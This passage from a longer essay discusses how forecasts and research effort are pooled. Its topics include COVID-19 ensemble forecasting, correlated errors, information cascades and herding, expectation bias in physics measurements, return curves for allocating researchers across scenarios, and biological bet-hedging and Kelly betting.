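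In case forecasting, the best team one month could be the worst the next. In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one in the US hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. Its weight in the weighted forecast rose just before the wave receded. Karlen-pypm predicted further growth, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened with another model during the Omicron wave.

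Deaths were easier to forecast because cases rose first, and a few teams did well consistently. The hub adopted the weighted method for deaths in November 2021 and capped each team's weight at 30% from January 2022. In Europe, about half of the models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best left very few forecasts for many places.

The median kept performing well because it needed no stable ranking of the teams and no single team could move it far. But it can discard the disagreement that might correct overconfidence. Suppose three teams give equally narrow ranges centred on 100, 200 and 300 deaths. A linear pool would give each range a third of the probability. Taking the median of their percentiles would give only the middle team's narrow range around 200.

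So the hub used its teams' disagreement mostly as protection against blunders. The hub's ranges for deaths tended to be too narrow. Ray and colleagues note that a linear pool would have expressed more uncertainty when the teams disagreed, but would also have been affected by extreme forecasts, so someone would probably have had to screen those out first. Screening is difficult because a forecast that looks absurd may come from a faulty program or from the only team that has noticed exponential growth. A median gives the forecast little weight in either case.

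### How different were the teams?

Dozens of teams took part, but their forecasts may not have been fully independent. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, compare the teams' errors on deaths with those of a naive forecast that repeats the latest figure. Between April 2020 and November 2021, the median model's error was 87% of the naive forecast's, the best model's was 67%, and the combined forecast's was 66%. For influenza, the CDC's combined forecast ranked second in 2021 and fifth out of 17 in 2022.

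Dudley and Eisenberg attribute the small gain over the best model mainly to the models making similar errors. Most teams used the same data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and relied on a small number of modelling approaches. In a subset of the models that forecast cases, errors had an average correlation of about 0.60, where 1 means perfectly correlated. When the researchers sorted these models into four groups, the average correlation within groups was 0.91.

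These correlations probably overstate how much the teams copied one another. An unforeseeable surge makes every forecast too low, including those of teams that reasoned independently. Sorting models into groups by similarity also raises the correlation within groups. Still, with a correlation of 0.91, each member of a group adds little information to what the others provide.

The gain of one percentage point also understates the hub's value. Nobody could have known in April 2020 which model would be best, and a random pick would have had an even chance of an error of 87% or more.

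Dudley and Eisenberg recommend that hubs publish how much each model improves the combined forecast, alongside its own accuracy. A team with mediocre accuracy could then earn recognition for using a new source of data, as long as its model still beat the naive forecast. Modellers and the people who assign weights currently reward mostly individual accuracy, which tends to make the models more alike.

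### When the record is short

In *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting* (2018), Higgins, Du and Smith warn that a multi-model forecast can mislead when there are few past outcomes to learn from. They generated as many outcomes as they liked from an equation in population biology, in which a population's size varies chaotically from one step to the next. They then wrote four imperfect models of the equation and fitted the forecasts and the models' weights using records of different lengths.

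With 2,048 past outcomes, the fitted weights hardly changed from one record to another. With 40, roughly what a seasonal forecaster might have, the weights varied widely, and useful models often got a weight of zero. In a record that short, a poor model can look good because one of its runs happened to land near a surprising outcome, and a single large miss can hide a good model's skill.

The short record harmed single models too. Fitting a model's ranges on 40 outcomes instead of 2,048 typically lowered its skill by between half a bit and two bits. A model that loses one bit gives, on average, half as much probability to what happens.

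When Higgins and colleagues fitted everything on 40 outcomes, the multi-model forecast still usually beat the best single model. It lost more often, especially at longer lead times, to a single model fitted on the long record. Their results are therefore a stronger argument against trusting fitted weights than against pooling. They also suggest that one good model might win if it had all the computing power the others use. The 54-run comparison on tropical temperatures had the opposite result, though it tested only one model.

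Equal weights avoid the fitting problem. In an example from Weigel with two seasonal forecasting models and 40 years of data, fitted weights did better than equal weights when fitted to the whole record, but worse when fitted to less than 20 years of data.

### What a one-off question lacks

Climate projections for many decades ahead use similar models and often come from the same centres, but there is no series of past outcomes to grade them on. Weigel compares the short-term forecaster to someone who can throw a die many times, and the climate forecaster to someone who must judge it by looking. A model's success at reproducing today's climate is a weak guide to how accurate its projections are, because processes that have little effect now may matter a great deal in a warmer world.

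Even equal weighting can favour one approach over others. Weigel notes that which models exist depends largely on the number of modelling centres and on their budgets and priorities. Several models share code or come from the same institute, so "one model, one vote" can count one approach several times. A forecaster could discover and correct the resulting error in seasonal forecasts, but the stated uncertainty of a century-long projection depends on assumptions that nobody can yet test.

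The COVID-19 hub told every team which quantities to forecast and in what form, so its staff could score the answers on a common scale. Its staff were also responsible for publishing a single combined forecast every Monday. Researchers who disagree about a one-off strategic question usually lack these advantages too. They often answer slightly different questions, many never state a probability, and nobody is responsible for combining their views.

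A field could fix some of this by having someone poll its members and score them on related questions that resolve sooner. But a correction that works on one set of questions may not suit another, as happened with the extremised forecasts of AI models. Because new results arrived every week, the hub's staff learned that their first average was fragile and that past success was a poor guide to the accuracy of case forecasts. A field waiting for a single outcome would discover the same mistakes only when it was too late to change the forecast.

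## Shared errors and herding

The COVID-19 case models that Dudley and Eisenberg compared had errors with an average correlation of about 0.60. Averaging can't remove shared errors. If the models' errors have equal variance, a simple average of even a large group with this correlation is less accurate than an average of two models with independent errors.

### How many people a crowd is worth

Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of their errors contains n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair. Taking the average divides that variance by n²:

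variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of n independent people would have a variance of σ²/n. A correlated group therefore does as well as a smaller independent group of this size:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With n = 100 and r = 0.3, the effective number is 100/30.7, so a hundred people are equivalent to about 3.3 independent people. Ten people with the same correlation are equivalent to 2.7, so the other ninety add only about 0.6 to the effective number.

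| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 100 people are worth | Any number of people are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

We can think of each person's error as the sum of a *shared error*, which is the same for everyone, and an individual error. The correlation r is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared error. Averaging shrinks the individual errors but not the shared error.

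The spread of estimates in a poll can't reveal an error that all the respondents share. If a hundred researchers all raise their estimates by ten, the spread stays the same, however far the estimates are from the truth. A narrow spread may therefore reflect either good evidence or a shared mistake.

The staff's choice of recruits also matters. Adding another hundred people with the same correlation would raise the effective number only from 3.26 to 3.29. Adding one outsider, whose errors are just as large but unrelated to the group's, would raise it to 4.26 if the staff gave that person about a quarter of the weight. Even if the staff weighted all 101 people equally, the outsider would raise it slightly more than the extra hundred would.

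The formula also applies to field two. Suppose each member has a 55% chance of adopting the view of one admired teacher and otherwise joins a camp independently, with probabilities equal to the true odds. The teacher also chose a camp with those probabilities. Any two members' choices then have a correlation of 0.55², or about 0.3. For independent members who are each certain, the pool's expected score was 0.62 × (1 + 1/n). Replacing n with the effective number gives a hundred members an expected score of about 0.81 instead of 0.63. If the teacher is in the water camp, nearly seventy of the hundred will join it.

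### Two people with the same clue

In the two-clue example, the two people who each said 94% had a calibrated average because their clues were independent. Now suppose both have seen the same clue. They still say 94% but are right only 80% of the time. The expected score of their average worsens from 0.235 to 0.360, the same as either would score alone. A calibrated pair would both say 80% and score 0.320, so overconfidence now makes the group forecast worse.

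If there is an even chance that both people have the same clue, the right forecast when both are favourable is 86%. The staff could work out the overlap from a long record, because people with independent clues would contradict each other on 32% of questions and people with the same clue never would. They couldn't tell from agreement on a single question whether the clues were independent.

Two competent doctors often give the same diagnosis because the patient has the disease, so agreement isn't a fault in itself. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) uses this kind of point against philosopher Finnur Dellsén's purported proof that agreement is more reliable when experts decide independently. The proof assumes that a dependent group and an independent one are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. But a dependent group agrees more often overall,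 so under this assumption all of its extra agreement is on false hypotheses. If we assume instead that the two groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the conclusion reverses.

The effective-number formula avoids this problem because r is the correlation between people's errors, not their opinions. But the staff observe only the opinions, so they need some idea of why the experts agree.

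Wright still thinks that experts should decide for themselves, because a group with more critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a false hypothesis. An expert can be persuaded by a colleague and still decide independently, as long as they weigh the colleague's reasons instead of simply adopting the conclusion.

### How sensible people come to ignore their own evidence

*Herding* happens when members move towards one another's views or choices, so that each adds less evidence of their own. Even rational people can herd when they see what others chose but not why, a process called an *information cascade*. Banerjee described this in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in separate work that year.

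Suppose researchers choose, one after another, between air filters and water treatment. At the start, each is equally likely to be the better project. Each researcher has an independent private clue that is right 80% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier choices but not the clues behind them.

The first researcher follows their own clue, so everyone can infer what it was. The second combines that clue with their own. If the two clues agree, the second researcher makes the same choice as the first. If they conflict, the odds are even again, and we assume that people follow their own clue in a tie. Either way, the second researcher's choice also reveals their clue.

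Suppose the first two researchers both chose filters. The third now knows of two clues for filters, which make the odds 16 to 1. A private clue for water would cut them to 4 to 1, still in favour of filters, so the third researcher chooses filters whatever their own clue says. The fourth researcher knows this, so they learn nothing from the third choice and are in the same position as the third, as is everyone who follows. If the first two had split, their clues would have cancelled out and the third would have been in the same position as the first.

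If each clue is right 80% of the time, the first two are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. A cascade therefore settles on the worse project in 4 cases out of 68, or about 6%. The hundredth researcher is right 94% of the time, no more often than two clues that agree, even though the group has a hundred clues. The loss is greater when the clues are weaker. If each clue is right only 60% of the time, the cascade settles on the worse project in 31% of cases, whereas a majority vote among 99 people who each followed their own clue would do so in about 2%.

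Individual calibration doesn't protect a field against a cascade. No one in this example is overconfident, and the third researcher, who has a private clue for water, correctly gives filters an 80% chance of being the better project. Overconfidence might protect the field, because a third researcher who believed their clue was right 95% of the time would act on it and reveal it to everyone else. That researcher would usually choose the worse project, but the others would benefit from the clue, so cascades are partly a problem of cooperation.

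An outside observer can easily misread a cascade. Someone who sees ten researchers in a row choose filters, and counts each choice as a separate clue, will put the odds at about a million to one. The odds are really 16 to 1, because the consensus rests on only two clues. This also makes the consensus fragile. If someone publishes a single contrary clue, the odds fall to 4 to 1, and the next researcher has reason to follow their own clue again.

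Researchers make repeated choices, which gives them chances to correct such mistakes. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies a model in which everyone receives new evidence in every period and sees everyone else's latest action. People in this model eventually learn the truth, but very slowly. When the evidence follows a bell curve, a group of any size learns more slowly in the long run than four people who share their evidence. After an early mistake, everyone may soon have strong private evidence against the consensus and still keep to it for a long time, because nobody else has abandoned it either.

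### When scientists share their data

Scientists publish results as well as choosing projects, which should make cascades less likely, but they may also want to do what their colleagues do. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, modelled scientists who choose between two treatments and share all their results with their neighbours in a network. Each scientist chooses the treatment with the higher score, which is its expected success rate, plus k for each neighbour who used it in the last round, minus k for each neighbour who used the other one.

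Their main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 made student doctors in Vienna wash their hands. About 10% of the mothers in their clinic had been dying of childbed fever, against 3–4% in the midwives' clinic next door. Deaths fell sharply, but his colleagues elsewhere rejected the practice. Weatherall and O'Connor put survival in this case at 90% without washing and 97% with it. If k is 0.01, four colleagues who don't wash add 0.04 to the payoff for not washing and subtract 0.04 from the payoff for washing. The difference of 0.08 outweighs the gain of 0.07 in survival, so a doctor who knows that washing works still won't do it.

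In the model, conformity generally made it harder for a community to reach a correct consensus, and could leave it permanently divided. Doctors who never try a treatment also produce no results for others to learn from, even if everyone shares their data. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that we can't know whether conformity explains the doctors' behaviour in Vienna. Semmelweis's colleagues also took offence at the idea that their hands were unclean and found his theory hard to believe.

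Conformity can help when people form their own opinions first. Weatherall and O'Connor discuss an earlier model by Zollman in which scientists get private information, state an opinion and then adopt the majority view among their neighbours. This often makes them more accurate, because the majority view combines independent evidence. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* similarly argues that other people's votes help a group if everyone has already voted independently, and harm it if they haven't.

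### What people do with other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of other people's opinions in a laboratory in Zurich. They divided 144 students into groups of twelve and asked each student six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times. For two questions they saw nobody else's answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw every individual answer. They earned money only for getting close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to conform.

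Seeing other answers greatly reduced the spread of the estimates but did not significantly reduce the group's error. (Lorenz and colleagues measured both on a logarithmic scale because a few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary average.) The truth also ended up further from the middle of the ranked estimates, so a range around the middle had to include, on average, about one more estimate on each side to contain it. Students who saw other answers nevertheless became more confident than those who did not.

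The results are less bleak than the paper's title suggests. The group's error equals the average member's error minus the spread, so if the spread falls and the group's error stays the same, the average member must have become more accurate. Becker makes this point in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* and cites a later analysis of the same data that confirmed it. On average, individual students became more accurate through the exchange, and the group's average was about as good as before. But a minister who took the students' similar estimates and confidence as signs of accuracy would have been misled.

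Becker also reports a larger experiment, published with Brackbill and Centola in 2017, on whether the effect depends on who sees whose answers. The experiment placed 1,040 people in networks of 40 and had another 320 work alone. Everyone estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar, then revised their answers twice. People in a network saw the average answer of those they were connected to. In half of the networks, everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half, one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest.

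| Change between first and last answers | Equal connections | One central person whose answer pulled towards the truth | One central person whose answer pulled away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the group's average | 10% lower | 43% lower | 19% higher |

In the equal networks the spread fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but the average member's error also fell, by 23%. The group's average improved because people whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, so they had more influence on the others. In the networks with a central person, the group tended to move towards that person's first answer. Across all questions, this produced no reliable improvement.

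The group's average may not reliably improve. In Becker's second experiment, on financial forecasts, individuals again became more accurate, but the group's average hardly changed. Equal connections are also not always best. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those in Zurich. Groups in which some people had more influence did better when the first estimates included a few wild ones. Wild guesses badly distort an equal average, but few people make them, so a randomly chosen influential person probably won't have made one. The COVID-19 hub dealt with the same problem by taking the median, which needs no influential person.

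These experiments concern numbers, which people can average. If the hundred members of field two all adopted the average of their views, each would say 50/30/20, and field two would become identical to field one. People choosing between projects can't compromise this way. If everyone joined the largest camp, all hundred would work on air filters, and the pooled forecast would give water and insects no chance. Conversation that does little harm to a field's average estimate can therefore still ruin its division of effort.

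### Physicists who agreed too well

Physicists state how uncertain each measurement is, so readers can check whether laboratories agree more closely than independent ones should. In 1935 Pease and Pearson published a measurement of the speed of light that Albert Michelson had begun before his death. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* lists it with the results that followed.

| Measurement | Speed of light in km/s | Stated uncertainty |
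|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | ±6 (assigned later) |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | ±15 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | ±10 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | ±14 |
| Value adopted in 1957 | 299,792.5 | ±0.4 |

The first four results lie within 5 km/s of one another and are all between 16 and 22 km/s too low. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776 km/s, with an uncertainty of only 4 km/s.

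Fifteen years later, Birge noted that eight results from this period, obtained by six investigators with four different methods, had agreed about twice as well as their stated uncertainties predicted. He thought that a precise experiment usually gives results far from the accepted value at first because of faults in the apparatus. The investigator looks for these faults until the result comes close to the accepted value, and "then he stops!" Each laboratory works honestly, but the accepted value determines which errors it finds.

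Isaac takes the title from an old story about Zanzibar, in which a retired captain fires a gun at noon and sets his watch by the watchmaker's clock, while the watchmaker sets the clock by the gun. The speed-of-light measurements escaped a similar loop partly because some people needed the value for other work. During the Second World War, engineers used radar signals to locate aircraft and found that the official speed of light gave them the wrong distances. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting radar for surveying, calculated the speed from distances known from ground surveys. In 1949 he published a value of 299,792.4 kilometers per second.

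The stated uncertainties call for some caution. Birge arrived at the ±6 for the 1935 result by separating "good" observations from "bad" ones. The spread of all the observations gives about ±13, which makes that experiment's error much less surprising. But if the laboratories had only underestimated their uncertainties, their results should have been further apart than those uncertainties implied, and they were closer together.

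Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* summarises a study by Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), who compared published measurements of several physical constants with later values and found that, with one exception, the stated uncertainties were too small. This shows overconfidence, but the physicists could have become overconfident independently, since anyone can overlook a fault in their own apparatus. Measurements of the speed of light also tended to cluster around one value for years and then jump to another. We would expect this pattern if physicists followed one another, but a hidden fault in a widely used technique could also produce it.

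The exception is better evidence of bias. It compared the standard unit of electrical resistance with the version kept by the US National Bureau of Standards, so everyone knew the ratio ought to be 1. Given the stated uncertainties, the results had only a 1 in 200 chance of being so close to 1. The experimenters must somehow have let the expected answer affect their work, though this could have happened without their looking at one another's results.

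Copying is easiest to detect when the same person measures something before and after hearing another result. Jeng describes such a case from about 1915. Einstein and de Haas expected a magnetic property of the electron, now called the *g-factor*, to be 1, and they measured 1.02. The correct value is roughly 2. The physicist Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of their result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

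Physicists can use a *blind analysis* to hide a result from themselves until the calculations are finished, so they can't stop looking for errors when the result seems right. Fairbank and his colleagues thought they had found free quarks because they measured electric charges very close to one third of an electron's. They then added a secret random number to their data, redid all the calculations and subtracted the number only at the end. The new charges were about 0.19 and 0.25 of an electron's, which matched no major theory.

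### Shared methods and shared machines

In other fields, copying is often harder to tell from a common cause. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, checked 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes against a large programme of automated experiments. Claims from a single paper held up 19% more often than expected by chance, and claims from several papers 45% more often, so repetition was some evidence that a claim would hold up.

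Agreement among papers was weaker evidence when they came from a centralised community, with many of the same authors and similar methods. Claims from separate teams with varied methods held up better. The effective-number formula predicts this, since five papers by overlapping teams provide fewer than five independent tests. But the study does not show that anyone copied a conclusion. A laboratory technique with a hidden flaw would mislead all its users, even if they never read one another's papers.

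A shared tool can also affect which questions scientists ask. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5% narrower, and scientists engaged with each other 22% less.

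A plausible explanation is that AI tools work best where data are plentiful, so scientists who adopt them independently still move towards the same subjects. That would be a common cause rather than herding, although ambitious researchers may also imitate successful colleagues. The study measured topics, not mistakes, so it is better evidence about how a field divides its effort than about its forecasts. Moving to a data-rich subject may be good for each scientist's career while leaving fewer people to work on other subjects.

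Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, give researchers another source of shared error. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

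Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and people who had never met would choose it too. Models from the same company or with similar designs shared more mistakes, which points to a common origin. Developers also train some models on the output of others, which is closer to copying, but the 60% figure can't separate copying from a common origin.

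The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing a mixed group of models with the best few could therefore improve the individual answers but reduce the gain from averaging them.

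## Dividing effort among scenarios

Herding can leave a field's smaller projects with no researchers while hardly changing the field's average estimate. The harm depends on how much more the researchers who left would have added to those projects than they add to the crowded one they joined.

Suppose the hundred researchers divide themselves among air filters, water treatment and mosquito nets, and only the project that fits the true scenario is useful. We score the result 1 if everyone worked on that project and 0 if nobody did. A *return curve* shows how the score rises from 0 to 1 as x, the share of researchers on that project, grows. To value a division of effort in advance, we multiply its score in each scenario by that scenario's probability and add the results.

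### Return curves and their best splits

In the best division, moving one person to another project can't raise the expected total. So the probability of a project's scenario times what one more person would add to the project must be the same for every project that has anyone on it.

If returns are constant, an extra person adds the same amount to a project however many people already work on it, so everyone should work on the most likely scenario. That gives an expected score of 0.50, while a 50/30/20 split gives 0.38.

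If a project's returns grow with the square root of its team size x, a team must be four times as large to achieve twice as much, and an extra person adds an amount proportional to 1/√x. The best division makes p/√x equal for all projects, where p is the probability of the project's scenario, so effort should be proportional to p².

If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of a team adds the same amount, and an extra person on a team of x people adds an amount proportional to 1/x. If the project's scenario has probability p, that person's expected contribution is proportional to p/x. The best division makes p/x equal for all projects, so the shares of effort should match the probabilities.

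These rules assume the scenarios are equally serious. If good preparation would save two and a half times as many lives in the insect scenario as in the air scenario, insects at 20% would warrant as many people as air at 50%.

The square-root rule divides effort among the three scenarios about 66/24/11, which is the best split under square-root returns. The minister's staff got the same numbers by extremising the average forecast, but as a forecast they were worse than the original average.

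| Split among A, B and C | Score if A | Score if B | Score if C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66/24/11 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.616 |
| 80/15/5 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.608 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.607 |
| Equal thirds | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.577 |
| Everyone on A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 5/15/80 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.407 |

A field of certain people split 50/30/20 gets 0.607, although none of them holds a reasonable belief. A field of calibrated people who all work on A gets 0.500. The certain people lose this advantage if their errors are skewed too far in the wrong direction, as in the 5/15/80 split. A 20/30/50 split still gets 0.529, but a 10/20/70 split gets only 0.460.

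The 80/15/5 split does as well here as 50/30/20, although its pooled forecast was clearly worse. Equal thirds score within about 6% of the best, and nobody needs to know the odds. A calibrated field whose members notice where others are working can reach 0.616, only slightly better than a field whose members are certain but divided into well-sized camps. Calibration therefore protects a field mainly against badly sized camps.

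Partial herding also harms the division of effort less than it harms the forecast. In the example where each member had a 55% chance of adopting the admired teacher's view, the expected score is about 0.57. Even if the teacher is in the insect camp, the field scores about 0.507, slightly more than if everyone worked on A.

The splits rank differently under other return curves. The next table shows, for each curve, how many researchers would do as well as the hundred if they were divided in the best way.

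| Split | Constant returns | Square root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on A | 100 | 66 | 0 |
| 80/15/5 | 91 | 97 | 78 |
| 66/24/11 | 84 | 100 | 94 |
| 50/30/20 | 76 | 97 | 100 |
| Equal thirds | 67 | 88 | 93 |
| 5/15/80 | 46 | 44 | 34 |

The zero appears because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single neglected scenario outweighs everything else.

### Which curve fits research?

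If value grows as x^a, with a between 0 and 1, the best shares are proportional to p^(1/(1 − a)). The square root is the case a = 1/2. The closer a is to 1, the more people should work on the most likely scenario.

*Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) estimated that scientists' output of papers grows as their number of coauthors to a power between 0.51 and 0.68, based on three sets of careers. For the disease, an exponent of 0.51 gives nearly the same split as the square root, and 0.68 gives about 79/16/5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could speed up technological progress, assumes that research output grows as the number of researchers to the power 3/4, which would give a split of about 87/11/2.

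The difference matters for field two. A crowd split 50/30/20 beats a crowd that is all on A only if the exponent is below about 0.70. At an exponent of 3/4, the 50/30/20 crowd gets 0.479, the crowd all on A gets 0.500, and an 80/15/5 crowd gets 0.516. The two sources' exponents therefore fall on opposite sides of that threshold, and neither source measures preparation for an uncertain future. One counts papers, and the other covers a whole economy's research and includes the caveat that its exponent is hard to estimate.

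There is also an argument for logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems in *Areas of endeavour*. Their difficulty varies enormously and has little to do with how useful their solutions are. Suppose the problems take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on months of work, and researchers solve the easiest first. Each new problem takes about as long as all the earlier ones together, so each doubling of effort yields roughly one more solution.

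Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and excludes cases in which one discovery is far more valuable than the rest. Work on a new disease is near its beginning and may depend on one discovery. The curve also can't hold all the way down to zero effort, because the first thing anyone did would then have infinite value, as a commenter on the forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* points out.

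Funders don't agree on a curve either. According to the same post, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that it modelled returns to funding through the charity evaluator GiveWell with a curve equivalent to an exponent of 0.625. It later wrote that it tended to treat returns to grants as logarithmic. Given the disease's odds, the earlier curve would put about 74% of effort on air, and the logarithmic one would put 50% there.

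### Projects with a minimum size

On all these curves, the first few people on a project each add at least as much as later ones. But some projects produce nothing until they reach a certain size, because they need an expensive laboratory or several kinds of specialist.

Suppose each preparation needs forty people and gains nothing from having more. An equal three-way split then finishes none of them. The 50/30/20 split finishes only the air filters and scores 0.50, the same as if everyone had worked on A. A 60/40/0 split finishes filters and water treatment and scores 0.80, but it requires the insect camp to switch projects, which people who are certain about insects are unlikely to do.

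If each preparation needs at least twenty people, the 50/30/20 crowd finishes all three and scores 1, while the 80/15/5 crowd finishes one and scores 0.50. Two splits that are almost equally good under square-root returns can therefore differ by a factor of two when there is a minimum.

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on whether funders should give a few large grants or many small ones. Most of the empirical studies found that returns flatten or diminish above a certain grant size, which varies by field and country. That favours spreading money out, but only among groups that are already large enough. The studies mostly measured scientific performance, such as publications, and a team can publish useful papers on mosquito nets long before it can supply a city with them.

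### Seeds and rabbits

Biologists have a different argument for spreading effort that does not assume diminishing returns. They use the term *bet-hedging* for traits that lower an organism's average success but make its lineage less vulnerable to bad years.

Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966) models annual plants whose seeds can germinate or stay dormant in the soil. In a version set out by Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, a seed that germinates produces Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad year. A dormant seed survives the year with probability V. If a fraction p of years are good, the population grows fastest in the long run when this fraction of seeds germinates:

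best fraction = (pY − V) / (Y − V)

Suppose half the years are good, Y is 4 and V is 0.9. A germinating seed leaves two seeds on average, which is better than a dormant one does. But if every seed germinates, the first bad year kills the whole population. The formula gives a germination rate of 35%. The population then doubles in a good year and shrinks to 58% of its size in a bad one, so it grows by about 8% a year over the long run. As Y becomes very large, the best fraction approaches p, as it does under logarithmic returns.

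The logarithm appears because a population grows over many years by the product of its yearly growth factors, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Bergstrom and Lachmann's *The fitness value of information* shows that over a single generation, organisms have the most offspring on average if they all develop into the type with the highest expected payoff. Over many generations, however, the most successful lineage produces each type as often as the environment that suits it occurs, provided that the wrong type leaves no offspring.

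If the wrong type does fairly well, there is less reason to hedge. Suppose three environments have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the right type leaves twice as many offspring as a wrong one. The best mix in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model is then about 88%, 12% and 0%, so no individuals specialize in the third environment. If the right type leaves five times as many, the best mix is 62.5%, 27.5% and 10%. Likewise, a research field needs to hedge less if air filters are of some use in every scenario.

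Cooper and Kaplan described in 1982 how a population could keep such a mix. Cooper's later account, *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (2013), gives the example of rabbits in a place where half the winters are snowy. White rabbits triple in number in snowy winters and hold steady in the others, and dark rabbits do the reverse. Over ten winters, five of them snowy, an all-white or all-dark population grows 243-fold. A population that starts every winter half white and half dark doubles each year and grows 1,024-fold.

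The population has to restore the mix every year. If white rabbits had only white young and dark rabbits only dark young, each breed would grow 243-fold over the ten winters, and the combined population would too, with no gain from the mixture. In Cooper and Kaplan's solution, all the rabbits have the same genes, which leave each one's colour to chance. About half of every new generation is then white, whatever happened last winter.

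These rabbits resemble field one more than field two. They all inherit the same odds, and each gets its coat by chance. The equivalent in research would be a hundred people who agree on 50/30/20 and draw lots for projects. Camps that recruit their own successors are more like two breeds of rabbit, and nothing in that arrangement returns the camps to the right sizes.

Cooper also considers a case in which dark rabbits only double in their good winters. A mix with 25% dark rabbits still grows 298-fold, compared with 243-fold for an all-white population and 32-fold for an all-dark one. Since dark rabbits leave fewer young on average, he calls their role "coin-flipping altruism". Grafen disputes that this is altruism in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, because an animal's contribution to later generations depends on how many young the others have.

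We can check Grafen's point with Cooper's numbers. The mixed population grows by a factor of 2.5 in snowy winters and 1.25 in the others. Relative to that growth, white rabbits multiply by 1.2 in snowy winters and 0.8 in the others, and dark rabbits by 0.4 and 1.6. Both colours average exactly 1, so neither makes a sacrifice. A similar balance isn't guaranteed for researchers, because their reasons for taking an unlikely project depend on how their profession rewards them.

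The evidence for bet-hedging in nature is good for some plants and weaker elsewhere. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* calls delayed germination the classic case and says that desert annuals clearly spread their risk this way. But Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, caution that biologists often can't tell whether a varied population comes from one set of genes that leaves the trait to chance or from several sets of genes. Similarly, an observer who sees researchers spread over three projects may be unable to tell whether they share a view and have divided the work or are each certain of a different scenario.

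### Gamblers who reinvest

The mathematics of bet-hedging comes partly from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considers a gambler who bets on a long series of races and reinvests the winnings. Betting everything on the horse with the best expected return gives the highest average wealth, but the gambler eventually goes broke. Wealth grows fastest in the long run if the gambler divides it among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning. If the track takes no cut, the gambler can ignore the posted odds.

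Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied a market in which every trader uses Kelly's rule to bet on whether an event will happen. The market's probability is the price of a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. They proved that this price equals the average of the traders' own probabilities, weighted by wealth. When the traders have equal wealth, the price is the linear pool that the minister's staff calculated.

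If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by their probability divided by the price. Someone who said 80% when the price was 50% ends up with 1.6 times as much money. If the event doesn't happen, that trader's wealth is multiplied by 20/50, or 0.4. Bayes' rule would multiply the weight of a hypothesis by the same factors, so the market updates correctly even if no trader changes their mind.

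Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a hundred traders, each with a fixed, random belief between 0% and 100% about the probability of an event. After 15 rounds in which the event had happened 10 times, the richest traders had beliefs near two thirds. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the event's observed frequency.

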